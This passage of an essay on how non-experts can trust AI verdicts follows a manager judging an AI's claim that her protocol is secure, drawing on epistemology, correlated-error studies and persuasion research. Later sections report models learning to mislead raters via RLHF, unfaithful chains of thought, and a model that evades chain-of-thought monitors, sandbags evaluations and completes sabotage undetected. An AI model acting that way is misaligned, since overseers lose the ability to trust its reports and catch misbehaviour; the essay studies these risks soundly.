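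As Graham words his principle, the default entitlement to be believed covers anything that seems to be a speaker, which would include machines. But the default can be defeated, and any adult who follows the news has heard that AI systems sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. That is a defeater, or close to one, and only evidence about the particular system can counter it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes a comparable point about people. Whatever default you start with, if a passer-by tells you a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters greatly whether he is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child.

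So the two camps ask much the same of the manager in practice. A hybrid view may fit her case best. It requires a hearer to have enough reasons of her own that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker's actual reliability supplies the rest. Even then, she may lack knowledge if she found a reliable source by luck. If she picked her system at random from ten that looked alike, and the other nine approve everything, many philosophers would say she doesn't know her protocol is secure, although some doubt that this kind of luck matters.

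### Arguments, appraisals and interests

Goldman asks how a novice could decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question directly, given the experts' training, but it also criticizes having them assess the experts instead. The manager's position is harder in one respect, because she may have no second system's answer to compare with the first.

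An expert's argument can help a novice in two ways. She may see for herself that its premises are true and support the conclusion, but she rarely can, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone in her position can't tell whether they are true. She may also judge how well the expert argues. If one of two experts answers every objection and the other can't answer any, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, since a coached witness can have both. They are weaker still in a language model, which answers nearly everything quickly and smoothly. Even rebutting objections is weak evidence if the system can produce plausible rebuttals for a false answer.

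Experts appraise other people through degrees and professional licences, whereas AI systems have test scores and reports from outside evaluators. A bar examination tests a small part of what a lawyer does, but people who pass it usually have many related abilities, because they acquired them together. An AI system may pass the same examination without those related abilities. Experts also rely on their own opinions about a subject when they appraise each other, so a cryptographer can check an AI system's answers to questions he can answer himself, but can't directly grade its answers to questions that are beyond him.

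Goldman thinks once we have verified a few experts, we can reasonably infer that the people they train are experts too. We may be able to make a similar inference from one version of an AI system to the next, but it is much less secure. A new version can differ from the old one in ways its developer did not intend, and the manager may not know that the version has changed.

A novice who can't follow the science can often still find out whether an expert has a stake in the conclusion. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The manager can also ask who built the system, who wrote its instructions and who profits if she approves the protocol. If her supplier operates the system, she has good reason to consult a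 different system.

But a bias is harder to notice when all the experts in a field share it. Developers who compete for customers all have a reason to build systems that people like to consult. If human ratings reward reassuring answers, systems from rival companies could all favor reassurance, and the manager could not discover this by comparing them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they operate without social or economic pressures. This is doubtful for systems that operators can instruct to mislead, and systems tested on the MASK benchmark often followed such instructions.

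### Agreement between models

The manager might put her question to several systems and trust the answer if they agree. Goldman shows when this adds anything. Let H be the claim that the protocol is secure, and let X and Y be the events in which a first and a second system say so. The strength of the combined evidence is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

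When two systems agree on a claim, the strength of the evidence is the weight of the first system's answer alone multiplied by a factor for the second system's agreement. If the second system is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, that factor is 1 and its agreement adds nothing, just as a guru's obedient followers add no evidence to the guru's word.

Suppose each system approves 95 per cent of secure protocols and 10 per cent of flawed ones, and the manager starts with even odds that a protocol is secure. One approval raises the probability of security to about 90 per cent. If the systems err independently, a second approval raises it to about 99 per cent. But if the second system approves 60 per cent of the flawed protocols that the first approved, the second approval multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and the probability rises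 to about 94 per cent.

Several measurements suggest that models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, where random choice would give 33 per cent. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

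These figures cover which wrong answer two models choose but leave out how often both are wrong. Two models may also choose the same wrong answer because it tempts models in general. Tieman and Markou (2026) address both problems in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of cases in which at least one was wrong, and corrected for how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum.

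Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to pick models that fail separately. They took 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately, which shows how many patterns the answers share. They then removed the part that character frequencies could explain. On ten other benchmarks, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failure beyond chance, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086, about half as much. Differences in what the answers meant predicted almost none of the shared failure, so two systems that say different things may still fail together. Tieman and Markou leave to later work whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group of them more accurate.

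Shared errors can make majority voting much less accurate. If fifteen models were each right 75 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote often went to a wrong answer because models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

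Asking one system repeatedly helps even less. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On 77 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of its attempts, and 48 per cent of those consistent answers were wrong. Consistency correlated with correctness for every model and test, but only weakly. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones answer such questions much better. Caution still applies to questions at the limit of a newer model's ability, because a system can consistently repeat the same mistake.

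Shared errors also affect an overseer that is a weaker AI system. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the key for marking the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct wherever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. Such an overseer could penalise a stronger system on the questions where it knows more than the overseer.

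Agreement from a second system is stronger evidence if that system reaches its answer by a separate route, or checks the first system's reasons for faults the first overlooked. Goldman counts both as partial independence. Whether the second system does either depends on the design of the checking procedure.

### What a clean track record shows

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. To use them, she has to know which past answers were right, and she can sometimes find out because a claim she cannot check at one time may become checkable later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special way of knowing, even if nobody else understands it.

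Suppose specialists have checked 300 randomly chosen claims that the system made about protocols and found no errors. If the system's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If the system were wrong 1 per cent of the time or more, that chance would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free checks gives approximately the same limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 checks without an error, and a single error in the first 300 would have raised it to about 1.6 per cent.

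The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If the 300 claims were all about small variations on ten designs, checking them might be little more informative than checking ten claims. The calculation also applies only to the same kinds of claim as the 300, made by the same version of the system under the same conditions. And the specialists could only have sampled claims that they were able to check.

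Suppose that they can check 80 per cent of the claims the system makes about protocols and can't check the rest. Its overall error rate is then

0.8 × (error rate on checkable claims) + 0.2 × (error rate on uncheckable claims).

The clean record limits the first rate to about 1 per cent. It places no limit on the second, so the overall rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 21 per cent. The manager's difficulty is worse than this range suggests, because she is asking about a particular claim. If nobody can check it, the second rate is the one that matters to her, and she would learn nothing about that rate from 3,000 more successful checks unless she made a further assumption.

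A non-expert who relies on a system's record on claims that people can check has to assume that the system is no more likely to be wrong about claims that they can't. This might be false for ordinary reasons. Claims may be hard to check because the questions are hard, and systems make more mistakes on hard questions. Developers can correct a system most easily on questions with known answers, so training may have made it accurate only on those. A system that can tell which answers people can check might also be more careful, or more honest, with those answers.

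The reductionist James Van Cleve says that the proportion of his checks that have turned out well matters, not the proportion of his beliefs that he has checked. He has confirmed thousands of small reports, such as that there is beer in the fridge, and this record is good reason to trust similar everyday reports. But Lackey objects that testimony is too varied for such a record to cover, say, reports of what happened in Greece 2,500 years ago. Trusting uncheckable claims about cryptography because the checkable ones turned out to be true raises the same problem.

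To support the assumption, evaluators could record answers to questions that nobody can settle yet and mark them once somebody can. They could pay for a few very expensive checks on a random sample of hard claims. They could also sort the 300 claims into three groups of 100 by how hard they were to check, and see whether errors become more common as difficulty increases. If no group contained errors, the upper limit on each group's error rate would be about 3 per cent. Finding no errors in the hardest group would be encouraging, although the manager's claim is harder to check than any in that group.

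Waiting works less well for her claim than for eclipses, because claims that something is safe can often be checked only when they are false. If someone publicly breaks the protocol, everyone will know the system was wrong. If nobody does, the protocol may be secure, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found or that an attacker is keeping secret.

### Watching for insincerity

Even a good record won't protect the manager if the system has a reason to mislead her this time. Elizabeth Fricker argues that hearers have a duty to monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and that those who don't are gullible. She uses this against non-reductionists, but Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that a non-reductionist can also require hearers to be alert to such signs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute may be mostly about labels.

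How well monitoring works matters more here than which side of the debate can claim it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at recognising false testimony, and infer that strictly requiring monitoring would leave us with very little justified belief. Others read the evidence differently. But whatever skill people have, they developed it by dealing with other people. A liar may hesitate or get nervous because he has to invent a story and fears being caught. A language model can compose a false sentence as easily as a true one, and developers train it to sound like a helpful person. So the manager can't infer from a model's calm or nervous tone what she could infer from a colleague's.

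Conversational AI systems often say that they are unsure, so Lange goes too far in saying that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. But these statements are useful only if the systems make them when they are likely to be wrong. In a small test in Ding's study, a model stated its confidence in its answers to 50 science questions and gave usable figures for 39 of them. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.21, with a margin of error that included zero. Later models may do better, but the manager would need evidence that hers does before she could treat "I am certain" as a sign that an answer is correct.

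She could also ask the question again without mentioning that her company hopes to launch next week, or ask in a fresh conversation whether the protocol is broken, and see whether the answer changes. A change would give her a reason to doubt it. A steady answer would be weaker evidence that it is right, because a system told to reassure customers might do so however she worded the question.

Specialists can monitor a system more thoroughly than the manager can, and this may be enough. Goldberg argues that small children, who can't recognise a defeater themselves, can still learn from testimony because reliable adults keep bad information away from them. On this view, a child's belief is knowledge partly because of the adults' thinking. The manager could be in a similar position if competent evaluators tested her system and would have warned her of any problem. This works only if the evaluators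 can detect the problem, just as a parent must be able to recognise a false claim to protect a child from it.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if the manager has good evidence that the system is far more reliable than she is, she must still decide whether to give her own opinion any weight. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should preempt one's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being weighed alongside them. Total-evidence views hold that the verdict is one reason among others, though often a very strong one.

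Lange applies both views to what he calls artificial epistemic authorities. His definition, adapted from Christoph Jäger, is that an epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than you to know about some subject, that can and will help you reach the truth about it, and that you correctly recognise as such. Lange thinks some AI systems already qualify, if authority depends on reliability and not on having beliefs.

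The main argument for preemption is that it leads to more correct answers. Suppose the system answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the manager answers 60 per cent correctly. She will be right 95 per cent of the time if she always follows the system, but only 91.5 per cent of the time if she follows her own opinion in one randomly chosen case in ten.

However, this counts only against ignoring the better source. If she disagrees with the system, has no other evidence and makes her mistakes independently, the probability that the system is right is still about 93 per cent. On a total-evidence view, she should therefore also accept its answer, with slightly less confidence. The two views lead to different conclusions when she has unusually strong evidence. Suppose she has just read that a university team has decrypted messages sent with the protocol, and such a report is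 99 times as likely if the protocol is flawed as if it is secure. The system's approval is 19 times as likely if the protocol is secure as if it is flawed. If she started with even odds, the protocol is now about five times as likely to be flawed as secure, provided that the system reached its verdict without the report. If she let that verdict replace her own reasons, she would have to disregard the report.

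Lange rejects preemption for AI systems and gives three reasons.

- Authorities overlook things, and a system's impressive record may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know.
- People who defer completely can get trapped with a bad authority. An AI system may make this worse if it also selects the information they see.
- A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained diagnosis has given up her grounds and received none in return. A system that explains itself avoids this in part, if its explanation can be trusted.

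Lange holds that users should defer to an artificial epistemic authority by default. They should withhold or reconsider deference if the claim lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The first three conditions concern whether the source deserves trust, and a defender of preemption could probably accept them. Lange's view differs from preemption mainly in the fourth. His advice to a user who has no relevant evidence of her own is therefore close to Zagzebski's, and he grants that preemption is most attractive in this case.

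### Whether the manager could tell

The four conditions help an overseer only if she can recognise them, and the manager's prospects vary.

- **Outside the validated domain.** She can read a list of the kinds of protocol on which evaluators have tested the system. But it may take a cryptographer to see that hers differs from them in a way that matters. If validation requires checked answers, a claim that nobody can check is always outside the domain, and she should never defer on the questions where she most needs help. To avoid this result, one has to assume that the system's reliability extends beyond what anyone has tested.
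- **Bias or recurring errors.** She can look for published failures and ask who has audited the system. Errors that nobody can recognise leave no such evidence, so finding none means less as the questions get harder.
- **A conflicting authority.** This is the easiest condition for her to use. If another good system says that the protocol is flawed, she can delay the launch without knowing which is right. If both approve it, they may have made the same mistake.
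- **Something the system hasn't considered.** She may know facts about her company that the system doesn't, for instance that several contractors have copies of the keys. Lange suggests giving such information to the system and asking again. She has to realise that the fact matters before she will mention it, though, and afterwards she has to judge whether the system has dealt with it or only talked her out of her worry.

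Lange accepts that few current systems meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy in the system's domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to tell whether these conditions hold. He thinks medical imaging systems come closest, because they have a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation, and clinicians can question an odd result. Marchal and colleagues likewise want trust to rest on properties that people can verify, including demonstrated competence and falsifiability. These properties are much easier to verify in a system that reads X-rays than in one that analyses a new kind of protocol.

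A non-reductionist might answer that the manager could know her protocol is secure without being able to show that she was entitled to believe it. It may be enough that all four conditions are absent and that she would have noticed the more obvious ones, even if she hasn't established that all four are absent. But her company has to choose which systems to rely on before it knows which answers are right, and it needs evidence it can cite for that choice.

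## What an explanation adds to an assertion

The system also explained why the manager's protocol is secure, and she found no fault in the explanation. Suppose it went like this:

1. Each message carries a tag, which the sender's software computes from the encrypted text with a secret key.
2. The server checks the tag before it decrypts anything, and rejects any message whose tag is wrong.
3. Nobody without the key can compute a valid tag for a new text.
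4. So an attacker who submits altered ciphertexts gets only rejections and learns nothing from them.
5. The encryption hides messages from an attacker who can't get anything decrypted.
6. So the protocol is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack.

As with any expert's argument, the manager can assess the explanation's steps herself or take it as a sign that the system is competent. She would no longer need the system's word if she could assess every step, but when she takes the explanation as a sign of competence, she still believes the conclusion because the system said so.

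### Which steps the manager can assess

Most explanations given across an expertise gap mix the two uses. With some patience, the manager can see that step 4 follows from the three before it, and step 6 from steps 4 and 5. One of her engineers can test step 2 by altering a message and seeing whether the server rejects it. But she can't assess steps 3 and 5, which depend on cryptographers' work on the protocol's standard components. She believes those two steps because the system stated them, so her belief in the conclusion rests partly on her own inference and partly on testimony.

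The explanation still helps her by changing what she must take on trust. Nobody has analysed her new protocol, but many people have studied its components, and she can ask one of those people about steps 3 and 5. The explanation also helps on the strict transmission view, because she could gain testimonial knowledge of steps 3 and 5 from cryptographers, who know them, and then infer the conclusion herself, even if nobody in the chain knows it.

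The inference gets weaker as the overseer takes more steps on trust. If she is 95 per cent confident in each of two such steps, and errors in them are independent, the chance that both are true is about 90 per cent. With ten such steps it is about 60 per cent. The conclusion might be true even if one of the steps is false, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

She may also overlook a missing step. Suppose the tag covers the encrypted text but not the initialisation vector, a value that travels with each message and affects how its first part decrypts. An attacker could then change the vector without invalidating the tag, and work out part of the target message from what the server returns. Steps 1 to 3 would all be true, but step 4 would be false. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of flawed reasoning chains, people rarely noticed errors of omission, perhaps because readers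 supply the missing premise themselves. People who missed an error often still reported high trust in the model.

### When being convinced is evidence

Since the manager can't assess every step, she might ask what her own conviction is worth. Like her approval of a protocol, it is evidence only if true claims win it more often than false ones do. Let T be the event that the claim is true and C the event that the explanation convinces her. Then

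P(T | C) / P(not T | C) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(C | T) / P(C | not T)].

Suppose an overseer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and she believes 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, she believes 90 true ones and 30 false ones, so a claim she believes has a 75 per cent chance of being true. If she believed 90 per cent of the false claims too, the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

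Explanations can lead her to accept more true claims and yet make her acceptance less informative, because its informativeness depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Suppose bare verdicts convince her of 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, so that a claim that convinces her again has a 75 per cent chance of being true. If explanations raise those rates to 90 and 60 per cent, she misses fewer true claims, but a claim that convinces her has only a 60 per cent chance of being true.

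The system's accuracy separately determines the starting odds. If 99 per cent of its verdicts on protocols like hers are correct, she could accept one without reading the explanation. The two rates matter more when nobody has a good estimate of the system's accuracy, as with claims nobody can check.

### How often true and false claims convince people

True claims may persuade people more than false ones do. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) sets out the argument that people are not gullible and that true claims have more and better evidence in their favour. It also raises the possibility that invented facts work just as well, and according to its title, models can persuade people of conspiracy theories too.

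*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured how explanations affect people's agreement with right and wrong answers. In a preregistered experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, after seeing a response from an AI system that was right half the time. When the response gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent, and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Wrong answers were popular even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Since half the AI's answers were right, an answer that someone agreed with had about a 46 per cent chance of being right without an explanation and 49 per cent with one. The explanations therefore made people more likely to agree with both kinds of answer, but only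 slightly better at telling them apart.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and came without sources, 71.4 per cent of participants wanted to ask one if they had seen no explanation, and 28.2 per cent if they had. The figures for wrong answers were similar. But the content of the explanations did affect people's judgments. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7 per cent when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. One response included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The manager could catch a contradiction of that sort, but probably not one between two statements about cryptography.

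Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people closer to her position: high-school graduates judging answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance examination. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. The table's rates for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

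| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Chance that an accepted answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 57.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 55.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% | 59.1% |

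Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But in their data, reasoning traces raised acceptance by 15 points for right answers and only about 2 for wrong ones. Each rate is based on around 100 judgements, though, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. In every condition, accepted answers were right only slightly more than half the time. Arguments on both sides did best, which is one reason for interest in having two systems argue before a judge.

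Conversation might give people more evidence for judging a claim than a fixed text does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. Depending on the condition, an AI adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth measured how much people still relied on it. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently right adviser 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Participants who got no feedback followed the right adviser 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues describe these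 two advisers as equally persuasive.

Arguments for true answers had an advantage over arguments for false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. The manager has no confident opinion about her protocol, and nobody will tell her tomorrow whether the system was right, so on this evidence a conversation with the system would not protect her much.

In many of these experiments, researchers told a model which answer to defend. The results apply well to a system instructed to reassure customers, but less certainly to one that makes an honest mistake. Its arguments might be weaker, or stronger if the same error misleads both the system and its reader. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Danry and colleagues found in 2025 that deliberately misleading explanations can persuade people better than accurate ones.

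Knowing a subject only partly protects people from being swayed by an explanation. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to commonsense questions were. The ratings changed when the answers came with a model's arguments for or against them, even though people hardly need an expert's help with common sense. Language models' ratings changed too, so AI overseers have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests such overseers on questions about images, using 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Including both lets the researchers tell whether a judge has become more lenient or better at spotting errors.

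### Systems that get better at convincing

Training can change both rates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the first model may learn to produce more of them.

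In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 35 people judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge its programs, with ten minutes for each. Training on human feedback barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people accepted more of the wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the reading task and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with a general one. Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The trained models also invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less, which would remove one of the few signs of error that readers can use.

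Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the code. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead.

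The original study is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. Its human measurements still show that a model can become much more convincing without becoming more accurate when the source of the reward can't check the answers. Human raters would have much the same problem with questions beyond their competence, although a capable system would at least have the information to answer correctly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports this. After training on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses got the top rating, but on the Marketplace benchmark the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading selections of true statements.

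AI systems are now more persuasive than very skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

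This experiment suggests why people were persuaded, though it doesn't measure the two rates because policy positions are not simply true or false. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

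A long technical explanation gives the manager more claims to take on trust, any of which could be false, but the larger number of claims may leave her more convinced. The shift in opinion from talking to an AI system does fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but she has to decide about the launch well before then.

### Why displayed reasoning invites deference

Many systems now show users some of their reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this can lead people to defer to the systems for bad reasons. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem to think, and so seem able to judge in a person's place. But people defer only when they also believe the system is better placed to judge than they are, and computers already have a reputation for precision and objectivity.

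The paper is a conceptual argument and includes no experiment of its own. Its most telling example comes from earlier research on medical AI, in which some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts. This was good reason to trust the system less, but they said that the model must know something they didn't. Lack and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues' skin-diagnosis experiments, in which experienced doctors resisted incorrect advice better than laypeople did.

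The results from Palod and colleagues partly fit this account. Participants who saw the model's full reasoning accepted more answers than those who saw only the answer, yet people rated reasoning traces and summaries as the least helpful explanations of how the model had reached its answer. Some participants may have been reassured by the amount of reasoning without following much of it. But this can't fully explain the increase, because most of the extra answers they accepted were right.

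### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the system's answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be a sound argument, and the reasons a faithful one reports can be bad. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is working text generated before the answer. Users often see only a summary of it, or a separate explanation that a model writes afterwards. Any of these texts may leave out something that helped produce the answer.

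Researchers can test for this by adding a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Suppose a tester submits 100 flawed protocols and the system approves 10. She resubmits them with a note that the supplier's chief engineer considers the design secure, and the system approves 50. About 40 of those approvals are due to the note. If all 50 explanations discuss tags and keys and none mentions the engineer, about 40 of them omit what led to the approval. Lack and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anthropic and by James Chua and Owain Evans as evidence that chains of thought are not always faithful.

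A test like this can find only influences the tester thought to plant. It also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect, since the system may have considered the tags and keys and used the engineer's opinion to decide a close case.

Developers also care about a narrower property called monitorability. The system card for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats it as the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI relies on this information because it uses automated monitors that read the chain of thought. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed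 it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks, without being detected.

OpenAI adds that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card also reports lower monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes its description of the decrease as "substantial". OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a system can misbehave less often and be harder to catch when it does. An innocent-looking chain of thought from such a system would do less to rule out an operator's instruction to reassure customers than one from an earlier model.

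### When unfaithfulness matters

A valid argument supports its conclusion regardless of who gives it or why. Mathematicians often guess a result long before they can prove it, and the published proof may look nothing like the reasoning that led them to the guess, but nobody trusts the proof less for that. If a cryptographer confirmed all six steps of the system's explanation, it wouldn't matter that the system had really approved the protocol because it recognised the supplier's name.

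Whether the explanation is faithful matters more when the manager takes steps on trust. She can confirm step 3 elsewhere because it is about a standard component, but steps 1 and 2 are about her own protocol. A system that approved the protocol because of the supplier's name might have written those two steps only because most protocols work that way. Its answer would then not depend on the details of her design, and she would be like the lottery ticket-holder, who knows the odds but not the result. A faithful explanation would be evidence that the system had examined the design and might have noticed if the check on the tag were missing.

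Unfaithfulness most weakens the indirect use. If the system wrote the explanation after settling on its answer, a good explanation is mainly evidence that the system explains well. Systems that explain well may also tend to get the answers right, but that needs separate evidence. And if training has favoured whatever readers find convincing, false claims will come with good explanations too.

A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will respond well to it. If the explanation showed that the system had relied on the supplier's reputation, the manager could see that this was a weak reason. But she might not recognise a subtle mathematical error, even if the explanation faithfully reproduced it. Lack and colleagues know of no evidence that faithful explanations lead people to reject wrong answers. They would prefer to rely on testing, as doctors do when they prescribe drugs that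 have done well in clinical trials, even if nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

That is good advice where such tests exist. When nobody can check a claim as a whole, an explanation may still break it into parts that people can check separately. The manager's engineer could send the server a series of messages, each with a different part altered. If the server accepted one with an altered initialisation vector, he would have found the flaw that the explanation left out.

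## How a weaker party can check a stronger one

The manager's engineer can find a gap in the system's explanation by sending altered messages to the server, because he picks the tests and sees the results for himself. In computer science, the theory of interactive proofs describes how far such checks can go. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover with much more, and has only a small chance of accepting a false claim. She doesn't have to trust the prover or be able to settle the question alone.

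### A check that needs no trust

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic, or essentially the same, if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point touches two lines. But no relabelling turns one into the other, because only the ring is in one piece. With thousands of points, a difference can be much harder to find, and no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly.

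Suppose a powerful system claims that two large graphs are different. The verifier can test the claim like this:

1. She tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim. If it is right, she tosses the coin again and repeats the test with a new shuffle.

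If the graphs are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, so a prover with enough computing power will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so a cheating prover can only guess and passes each round with probability 1/2. It passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

That figure is the chance that a false claim passes, which differs from the chance that a passing claim is false. But the test is so strong that the difference rarely matters. Even if only one such claim in a thousand were true, a claim that passed 20 rounds would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of being true.

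The guarantee holds whatever the prover believes or wants. It also holds for every pair of graphs, so the verifier doesn't have to assume that a good record on easy cases extends to hard ones. But she does have to carry out her own part correctly. If the prover could read her computer's random numbers, it could pass every round even if the two graphs were identical.

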